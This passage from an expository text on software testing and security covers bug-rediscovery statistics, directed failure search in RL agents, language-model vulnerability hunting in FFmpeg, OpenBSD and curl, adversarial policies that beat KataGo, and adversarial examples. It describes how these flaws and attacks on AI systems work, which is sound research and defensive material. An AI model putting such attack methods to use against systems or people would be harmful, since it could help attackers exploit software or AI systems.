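Anderson's figures for Brian's first year would be right if Brian had 100 million hours. Even then, ten years of random testing would give him only a 63% chance of finding Paddy's bug. Anderson restated the example in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. In both papers he leaves out the faulty figures without mentioning an error. He gives the defender a million hours and says that the defender has very little chance of finding the attacker's bug, which is correct, since the chance is 0.1%.

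The correction makes the argument stronger. Brian would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding Paddy's first bug. After ten years, Paddy has found about ten bugs, nine of which Brian hasn't found. Even if Microsoft fixed every bug Brian reported in the first year, the average time Paddy needs to find a bug would rise only from 1,000 hours to 1,010.

Suppose there are N bugs and each causes an average of r failures per hour of testing. The attacker finds one after 1/(Nr) hours on average, but the defender needs N times as long, 1/r hours, for a 63% chance of finding that same bug.

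Giving every bug the same failure rate simplifies the arithmetic, but it makes Brian's work look more futile than it would be under the k/t law. Suppose instead that the million bugs had rates spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one failure per 100 hours to one per trillion hours. Then k would be about 43,000. After Brian's first year of testing and fixing, which is 10 million hours, Paddy would need about 230 hours to find a bug. After ten years, he would need about 2,300. Brian would make real progress because he would keep removing the bugs that Paddy was most likely to find. In the original example, the same nine additional years lengthen Paddy's search by about 9%. Even with varied rates, though, Paddy's search takes only one hour for every 43,000 hours of Brian's testing.

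### Three ways out

Anderson considers three ways the defender might escape. The first is that few bugs matter for security. If only 1% do, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find one, which he could get by recruiting 100 volunteers or, more realistically, by trading information with other groups. The true share is hard to know. Littlewood cites a British Ministry of Defence study of the software in the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, which estimated 1.4 safety-critical faults and 23 others per thousand lines, or about 6% critical. Safety-critical faults are not the same as security faults, though. A lower share means the attacker needs proportionally more hours, which might be more than a small group can manage. But it doesn't improve Brian's chance of finding any particular bug, which is still only 1% a year.

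The second way out is a single fix that removes many bugs. Anderson's example is a new compiler that eliminates every stack overflow, a common error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. If half the bugs were stack overflows, the compiler would remove as many bugs as 69 years of Brian's testing, but Paddy's search would only double, to 2,000 hours. To make it ten times longer, such fixes would have to remove 90% of the bugs.

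Bugs with a common cause can also help attackers. Anderson notes that when stack overflows were new, an attacker could write one program to bombard a system with unsuitable inputs and see what happened. The cryptographic processors that banks use to protect PINs had attracted little attention for most of their 20 years in use. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology soon became largely ineffective.

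The third way out is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that defenders can find all its bugs. This changes the odds much more, because Brian can concentrate his tests. Brady and colleagues calculate that if a program is uniform and divides cleanly into K equal parts, t tests on one part improve that part as much as Kt random tests on the whole program. Suppose the critical core is a thousandth of Windows and contains 1,000 of the million bugs. Tests of the core would trigger each of its bugs once per million hours instead of once per billion. Paddy could target the core too, and would still need about 1,000 hours to find his first bug. But after a year of Brian's testing, the core would have only about a 4% chance of containing any bugs.

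Those odds again depend on all the bugs being equally rare. If the core had some much rarer ones, Brian would miss them. Anderson himself doubted, for commercial reasons, that operating system vendors would build a minimal core soon. They compete for application developers, and a minimal core would make applications harder to write.

### Making bugs easier to find

Anderson's 2002 paper shows that, under the standard assumptions of reliability models, making bugs easier or harder to find affects the attacker and the defender equally, so the effects cancel out. People who argue about whether companies should publish their source code often assume instead that making bugs easier to find would give the defender an advantage, or that making them harder to find would put the attacker at a disadvantage.

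Suppose hiding the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then find only as many bugs as t/λ hours would with the source. More bugs remain, so an attacker with the source would find failures at a rate of λk/t. An attacker without it works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to k/t. If 10,000 hours of testing produce a system that fails every 10,000 hours when everyone has the source, the same amount of testing gives the same failure rate when no one has it.

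Hiding the source helps if defenders can see it and attackers can't, because the attacker's rate is then k/(λt). But Anderson expects this advantage to disappear quickly when a company relies on outside testers. Even if λ were 100, tens of thousands of customers trying out an early release would soon contribute far more testing than a few dozen employees with the source.

Anderson lists the assumptions in the later version. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent and identically distributed, testers must discover them at random, and the vendor must fix them at once. The result also relies on the k/t law, which requires bugs with many different rates. His own example of Paddy and Brian doesn't meet this condition, because its bugs all have the same rate. If publishing the source made each of those billion-hour bugs ten times easier to find, then after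 Brian's first year of testing Paddy would need about 110 hours to find a bug Brian had missed, compared with 1,010 if the source stayed secret. Brian would also find about ten times as many bugs, but still less than 10% of them.

Vendors also don't fix bugs at once. Adams reported that IBM fixed a bug the eighth time customers reported it. And attackers may be better testers. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it and put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. Anderson says that evaluators paid by the vendor are often nowhere near as good at finding flaws. He presents the theorem as a way to identify which differences between open and closed systems matter, and doesn't claim that real systems are always equally secure.

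When the assumptions do hold, a better bug-finding tool that both sides can use doesn't change their relative position. The attacker still finds a failure after t/k hours.

### How often two searchers find the same bug

The argument so far assumes that attackers and defenders find bugs independently. If they tend to find the same bugs, the defender's work gives more protection. Experience with ordinary testing suggests that different people find different bugs. According to Brady and colleagues, one team can test a program until it seems very reliable, and another tester will then often find several important bugs quite quickly.

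Researchers have measured how often two parties report the same security bug. Ozment (2005) studied Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that the company credited more than one discoverer for just under 8% of vulnerabilities. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of their paper gave a higher rate for Chrome because it counted repeat reports by the same person and duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically.

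These rates are well above the 1% in the corrected example, but an attacker can make up for that by finding more than one bug. If the defender has a 12.7% chance of knowing about each bug, independently of the others, an attacker with two bugs has a 98% chance of having at least one that the defender doesn't know about. At the Android rate, an attacker needs three bugs for a 99% chance.

The true overlap could be higher or lower than the measured rates. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. People have little reason to report a bug after the vendor has fixed it, so more people might eventually rediscover a bug that stays unfixed. But the data come mostly from people who report bugs to vendors, and attackers may look for different bugs. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency can combine several flaws that would be useless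 to a less capable group.

Discoveries also come in clusters. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other. Two independent searches at a steady rate would have been unlikely to find it so close together. A new technique or a sudden interest in one piece of software can lead several people to the same bug.

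Researchers disagree about whether finding and fixing security bugs makes the remaining ones harder to find. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2004) used vulnerability discovery dates to estimate how quickly the supply runs down, which by Anderson's summary is very slowly. If so, publishing a fix may do more harm than good, because patched software is hardly any safer and attackers learn how to break into every unpatched computer. Rescorla's data could not include vulnerabilities that nobody had found by the end of the study. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard vulnerabilities were to find in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. It concludes that discovering and fixing vulnerabilities clearly makes the attacker's job harder, and recommends encouraging outside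 researchers to concentrate on development releases.

Both findings make sense if some bugs are much easier to find than others. Suppose Windows had, in addition to Anderson's million bugs, just 100 with a mean time to failure of a million hours instead of a billion. Paddy's first find would be one of these about 9% of the time, and Brian would almost certainly have found it within a year. Brian's overall chance of having found Paddy's bug would rise from 1% to 10%, close to the measured rate for Chrome. Fixing those 100 bugs would be worthwhile, but afterward the chance would fall back to about 1% for each year of testing. So even a high rediscovery rate may be a poor guide to the bugs that remain.

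Language models may increase the overlap, since attackers and defenders can use the same ones. After Anthropic described the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw in April 2026, several groups reported that their own language-model tools could find it too. One analyst spent less than $12, working from the compiled program without the source code. The prompt asked only for memory errors in the code that handles H.264, the video format involved. But these groups already knew the flaw existed, and the analyst had refined the tool's rules after a first run failed to connect all the steps. Even then, the tool rated the flaw as plausible but unverified. These results show that such tools can recognize a known bug cheaply. To measure a rediscovery rate, researchers would need to compare searches by people who didn't know what the others had found.

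## How directed search finds rare failures

In the previous section, the attacker and the defender both tested at random. If a random input fails with probability p, then k independent attempts find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently triggers a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is roughly kp when kp is small. A thousand attempts therefore have about a 0.1% chance of triggering a one-in-a-million failure. A 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p.

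A searcher who knows something about where the failures lie can draw inputs from a distribution Q that favors likely failures, instead of the test distribution D. Each attempt then succeeds with probability q = Q(F), the sum of Q(x) over every x in the failure set F, and at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If F isn't empty, q can be as high as 1, however small p is. For the 64-bit program in the first section, p is 2⁻⁶⁴, but q is 1 for a searcher who has read the constant in the code and tries it.

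### Sources of direction

A tester who can read the code can work out which input reaches a rare branch instead of guessing. Random testing needs about four billion attempts to enter the branch from the first section, which runs only when a 32-bit input equals 10, but a tester who can see that condition needs only one. Whitebox fuzzing tools automate this by running the program, recording the conditions it checks, and solving for an input that would change the result of one of them.

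An attacker who can't read the code may still get feedback from failed attempts. Suppose the 64-bit program compares its input with the bad constant one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, and the attacker can measure how long this takes. The attacker tries values for the first byte until the program takes slightly longer, then moves on to the second. With eight bytes and 256 possible values for each, the search takes at most 2,048 attempts instead of 2⁶⁴. If the program hashed its input first, a nearly correct guess would look no different from a bad one, and the attacker would be searching blindly again. (Attacks on image classifiers use much finer feedback, the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change to each pixel on the model's error.)

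Sometimes the only feedback from an attempt is whether the system failed, and the system almost never fails. A searcher can then try to learn from a related system that fails more often.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), using two simulated tasks to test agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to control something. In the first task, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the second, an agent started in a random pose and had to keep a humanoid body with 21 movable joints standing. It failed if the head dropped below a certain height.

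The researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability that an agent would fail from a given starting condition (the shape of the track or the initial pose). The search drew a batch of conditions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with a new batch until the agent failed. Rating a condition takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the agent. If the predictions were perfect, the best strategy would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single condition with the highest predicted probability, but they were imperfect, so the search kept drawing new batches.

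Training a predictor of failures requires examples of failure, but after nearly 300,000 episodes of training (an episode is one run from start to finish), a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls from the trained agent would have taken far longer than training it had. The agent had fallen often earlier in training, when it was less skilled, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the training records. They included as an input how far along in training the agent was in each episode.

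They use a simplified model to explain why this can work. In this model, the probability of failure is g(x)·h(θ), where g depends on the starting condition x and h on the version of the agent, θ. If an early version fails r times as often as the final one, the predictor has r times as many failures per episode to learn from and learns g that much faster. Its estimate of h for the final version may be badly wrong, but h is the same for every starting condition, so the error doesn't affect which one looks most dangerous.

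The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each task.

| Task | Random search, median (range) | Directed search, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Someone who tested the median humanoid agent on 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. Even with 300,000 episodes, that chance would be about 6.5%. With the predictor, each episode has about a 1 in 33 chance of producing a fall, so 100 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

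The search could choose only among tracks and poses drawn from the distribution that the agents had trained on, so enough random testing would have found the same failures. They therefore can't be explained by inputs unlike anything in training, which is an explanation often given for why machine-learning systems fail under attack.

The savings in time were smaller than the savings in episodes because the predictor took time to train. For the humanoid, random search took 77 hours to find a failure. Directed search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which made it 61 times faster overall. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had made the agent fail during training, often beat random search on the humanoid, with a median of 10,000 episodes. However, one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed under others.

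Directed search can also help measure p. Uesato and colleagues chose dangerous conditions more often than chance would. Because they knew how much more often, they could correct for it by giving each failure less weight in the estimate. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. In another experiment, they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The directed method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

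This approach relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training had left it with an entirely new weakness, the predictor would have had no examples of it.

### FFmpeg and OpenBSD

The FFmpeg flaw from the first section appears only in a video frame with 65,536 slices, because one slice then has the number 65,535, which FFmpeg reserves for empty positions. Following an ordinary programming habit, FFmpeg sets every bit in its table of 16-bit slice numbers to one before using it, so each empty position holds 65,535. Carlini and colleagues trace this choice to 2003, when FFmpeg first supported the H.264 video format. A rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

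Random files almost never meet the condition. Suppose a generator makes valid video and, after each slice, has a 99% chance of adding another to the frame. Its frames would average 100 slices, already far more than real ones, but the chance of a frame reaching 65,536 would be 0.99⁶⁵⁵³⁵, or about 10⁻²⁸⁶. At 99.9%, it would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. A slice is a run of 16-by-16-pixel blocks, so if no two slices share a block, the frame also needs to be at least 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, about twice the area of a 4K picture.

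Feedback about which lines of code run doesn't help much either. Many fuzzers, the programs that generate such test files, keep any file that reaches a new line and build further files from it. But the faulty line runs for the third slice just as it does for the sixty-thousandth, so this method doesn't favor files with more slices. Someone reading the code needs to notice only that the counter can exceed the highest value the table can store and that this value has a special meaning, and can then calculate how many slices trigger the fault.

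Automated tests ran the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic's announcement. News sites such as PiunikaWeb (2026) repeated the figure and credited Anthropic. People often cite it as the number of tests, but a single file can run a line many times. If this line runs once per block, for example, five million runs amount to about 20 seconds of high-definition video. Very likely none of the test files had a frame with anywhere near 65,536 slices.

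To find such flaws, Anthropic's researchers first had Claude Mythos Preview rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. They then asked many copies of the model to find a vulnerability, each in a different file, beginning with the highest-rated. A copy would typically read the code, guess what might be wrong, and run the program to check. For memory errors like the one in FFmpeg, a standard tool called AddressSanitizer checked whether the error was real.

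The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs, cost roughly $10,000, and also found several other important vulnerabilities. The figure of under $50 that is sometimes quoted in discussions of this work is for a different flaw, a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It covers only the run that found the flaw, out of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The blind-search formula still applies, with q in place of p. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that flaw, a thousand runs have a 63% chance.

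An attacker could use the OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine remotely. The flaw is in how OpenBSD handles messages that report which ranges of bytes the other computer has received. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. To cause the crash, a message has to close the only gap and open a new one at the same time, so its starting position has to count as both before the gap and after the last byte received. That is possible only because positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap around to zero, and OpenBSD uses the sign of their difference to determine which of two comes first, which gives the wrong answer when they are about 2³¹ apart. The number of starting positions that pass both checks equals the number of bytes from the start of the gap to the last byte received. If that is 1,000 bytes, a random starting position passes about once in 4.3 million attempts, and the rest of the message has to be right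 too.

Carlini and colleagues also report a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz already fuzzes regularly. They ran the model once at each of roughly 7,000 points where outside data enters the software. It produced 595 crashes of the two mildest grades, about one for every twelve runs, and took full control of the program in ten cases. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced only one crash more severe than those two grades.

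### The same model on curl

Anthropic chose which results to describe. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, call them a "highlight reel" and note that the company did not publish the model's false-alarm rate before filtering.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by Daniel Stenberg, describes a less selective result. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Someone with access to the model ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was a bug with no security consequences. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with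 hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, since he saw no sign that it found problems much better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. He also thinks that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyzer, and that projects that don't use them are leaving those flaws for attackers to find.

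The curl result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. It came from a single scan of a program that people had already fuzzed for years and searched with several similar tools, while the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs to find. The curl scan also reported no memory errors, so AddressSanitizer couldn't check its five claims and people had to judge them. A low success rate makes more work for defenders, who have to look at every claim, than for attackers who can test the claims themselves and need only one that works.

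### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Software flaws like these are in code that few people had checked for them. Programs that play the board game Go are harder to attack, because they train entirely against an opponent that is trying to win. The best ones have been far stronger than any human for years.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) notes that a program may win most of its games without playing perfectly. It defines superhuman play as getting better results than people or strong programs, and perfect play as choosing a best move from every legal position. It compares the two in Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for an exact solver to judge every move. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to check, but researchers can look for mistakes by training an opponent to find them.

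*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied directed search to KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program explores possible continuations before it plays. The number of positions it explores per move, called *visits*, measures how thoroughly it searches. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. In the games themselves, their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

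The researchers trained their program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the program planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started it against earlier versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as it improved. The weaker versions played the same role as the clumsy early agents in the humanoid experiment.

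The first successful opponent exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the scoring rules in use, then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the opponent took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a new opponent.

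The new opponent found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a loop, then surrounds and eventually captures the whole group while KataGo fails to protect it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, and it still lost 72% of the games at 10 million visits per move.

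The opponent beats a program that beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so it cannot simply be a better Go player. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by themselves.

KataGo's record of wins against other programs and people did not reveal this weakness. Wang and colleagues note that self-play usually exposes the exploits that are easy to find, and training then removes them. But self-play is still a kind of sampling, because it tests a program on the positions that two copies of it tend to produce. The trained opponent steered the game toward other positions.

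### Attempts to defend KataGo

A novice can quickly learn to defend against the loop attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against it by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made positions containing these loops. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The training stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

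| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on loop positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, though the vision transformer program needs many more to match top professionals.

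The attacker in the first row used a new attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. The attacker needed only 6% as much training compute as KataGo, though it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The attackers in the other four rows used new versions of the loop attack.

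Tseng and colleagues defended KataGo over nine rounds, alternating between training an attacker against it and training it against that attacker. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers almost every time. They then trained a new attacker that hadn't played any of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% as much compute as the defended program. It won 81% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits. The defense did help at 4,096 visits, where the new attacker won only 4%. But the attacker from the final round, trained with 26% as much compute as the program it attacked, still won 42% of its games when KataGo had 65,536 visits.

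The vision transformer was a test of a theory about the cause. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighboring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large loops. A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the first transformer-based program to play at a professional level, and it was vulnerable too. At 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against anything like it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays its equal may never have to correct a mistaken rule.

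*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games that the original attacker had played, the network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But those games were already fixed, and nobody trained a new attacker against the network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and the shortage of new attacks limited the defense. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

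### Results from 2026

KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone head start in each. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin lost the first game and won the other two. He had studied the program for months, and some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Afterward he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two. The loop attackers beat KataGo without a head start, even though amateurs can beat them.

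Around the end of that month, KataGo's developers released new networks based on transformers. The analysis service AI Sensei found that they made fewer mistakes in complicated fights with the same amount of search. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against attackers trained to beat them. The earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume they are safe.

People may also have got better at the attack. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing absurd moves, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on 凤凰网. He said that researchers discovered the method by setting very weak programs against strong ones, and that it can work even if the program starts nine stones ahead. The post includes no game records, but the account fits what Wang and colleagues found.

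*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares ordinary results with results against trained opponents more directly, using programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Some programs were so evenly matched that 1,000 games, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, were too few to separate them reliably. When the researchers trained opponents to exploit some of the programs, two closely matched ones came out 28 points apart. The exact gap is uncertain because they trained only one opponent per program, and a second attempt could have found a worse weakness in either program. Another program had a narrow lead over a rival, which the researchers confirmed in a long series of games. They did not train an opponent against it, but they think it is probably easier to exploit.

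## Why rare errors can lie close to almost every input

To beat KataGo, the attackers had to steer the game into positions that the program rarely encountered. Attacking an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a class such as "dog" or "truck", is usually easier. An attacker can start from almost any correctly classified picture and find a change, too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier assign it to a different class. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that recognizes a panda in one picture but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

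Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts their suggestion that these examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie next to virtually every test case, much like the rational numbers. A program that tells positive numbers from negative ones but gets every rational number wrong illustrates the idea. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the program's failure rate is exactly zero. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so the distance to the nearest failure is also zero.

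The example proves that even a very low failure rate doesn't guarantee any distance between ordinary inputs and failures. As *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* also points out, the example doesn't explain why training would produce a network with such a peculiar failure set. Part of the explanation came from a task much simpler than image recognition.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed a task in which they knew both the test distribution and the right answer for every input. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points were at distance 1 from the origin and half at distance 1.3, so they formed two spheres, one inside the other. The classifier had to decide which sphere a point belonged to. A one-line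 program could do this by calculating the point's distance from the origin, but the researchers trained a neural network on 50 million random points.

They then tested the network on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate was below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. (The paper puts it below one in 10 million, which 20 million clean tests support with only about 86% confidence.)

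Next, they searched for errors by starting from a random point and following the network's gradient toward a mistake in small steps. They returned the point to its sphere after each step and stopped at the first error. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, or about 10 degrees around the sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, about seven times as far.

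Testers missed the errors only because the errors covered so little of the spheres' surfaces. As in the driving and humanoid tests, unfamiliar inputs can't be the explanation, because every error lay exactly on one of the spheres and random sampling favors no part of a sphere over any other.

The number of dimensions made a large difference. With the same training procedure, the search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error leveled off at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 in 500 dimensions.

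### How 325 wrong coefficients pass 20 million tests

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could calculate. After a suitable rotation of the axes, this *quadratic network* computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's are coefficients set by training. It assigns the point to the outer sphere if the total is more than 1. To get every point right, all 500 coefficients must be between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

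After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. The main text of Gilmer and colleagues' paper gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated failure rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a chart caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. At either failure rate, no practical amount of random testing would have revealed the wrong coefficients.

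The network passed because its wrong coefficients cancel out on random points. Suppose that half of the coefficients were 0.4 and half were 1.2, so that all 500 were wrong. The squares of the coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1. For a random point, each half of the coordinates contributes about half of that sum, so the network's total is about 0.8, which gives the right answer. The network makes a mistake only if the coordinates with coefficient 1.2 contribute more than three quarters of the sum, and the chance of that is about 10⁻¹⁷. But an attacker can start from a typical point and cause a mistake by enlarging those coordinates and shrinking the rest, which moves the point only 0.26 along the sphere.

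With an unlimited supply of training points, the quadratic network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started with a perfect network, whose coefficients were already correct, and continued training it. The average loss on test points went down but the worst-case loss went up, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. The training procedure was minimizing the average loss, which hardly depends on such rare inputs.

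### The cap bound

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a given failure rate on this task must have errors close to most points, because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator.

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n over the surface. When n is large, any one coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, that standard deviation is about 0.045. If we treat the first coordinate as a point's height above the equator, about 95% of the surface is within 0.09 of the equator's plane, although the poles are at heights 1 and −1. On an ordinary globe, the same band covers 9% of the surface.

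Now suppose that a classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, where μ is its failure rate. Among all sets with this share of the surface, the one with the greatest average distance from a random point on the sphere is a *cap*, the part of the sphere above some height h. Gilmer and colleagues take this result from an existing theorem about spheres.

The share of the surface above height h is the probability that a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√n exceeds h. Setting this equal to μ gives

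h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normal variable has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. A typical point is near the equator, so it is about h away from the cap. Across all possible arrangements of the errors, h is roughly the greatest average distance to the nearest failure. For n = 500 and μ = 10⁻⁷, h is 5.20/22.4, or about 0.23.

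(The proof sketch in the paper multiplies the distance by √2. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plotted leaves this factor out and agrees with their simulations, and for points near the equator the correct factor is indeed close to 1.)

For each failure rate, the table gives the number of random tests needed to support it and the distance it allows. The last column is for a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of color values in a 32-by-32-pixel picture.

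| Failure rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Greatest average distance, n = 500 | Greatest average distance, n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.41 | 0.17 |

In 500 dimensions, reducing the failure rate from 1% to 10⁻⁷ makes errors 100,000 times rarer but only a little more than doubles the greatest possible distance. Doubling it again would take a failure rate of about 10⁻²⁵.

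Real errors could be much closer than the maximum distance the bound allows, since a network's errors need not form a cap. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and compared the distances they measured with the bound. The distances were close to the bound for every network. On this task, then, the only way to move errors much farther away was to make fewer of them. The bound doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the quadratic network that learned from unlimited data.

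A tester can use the bound only to show that a system is vulnerable. If one random point in 10,000 fails, then in 500 dimensions the average distance to a failure is at most 0.17. A test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the bound requires a lower limit, so the errors may be close by, far away, or nonexistent.

### Errors in random noise

Random tests can give a useful failure rate if the inputs are hard enough to produce some failures. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made many copies of a picture, added random noise to each, and counted how many the classifier got wrong. They used Gaussian noise, which changes each of the picture's n color values by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The whole change has a typical length of σ√n.

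Suppose first that the classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates the pictures it gets right from those it gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at this boundary can carry a copy across it, and that part has standard deviation σ however many dimensions there are. If a share μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the original picture must be at distance

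d = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ)

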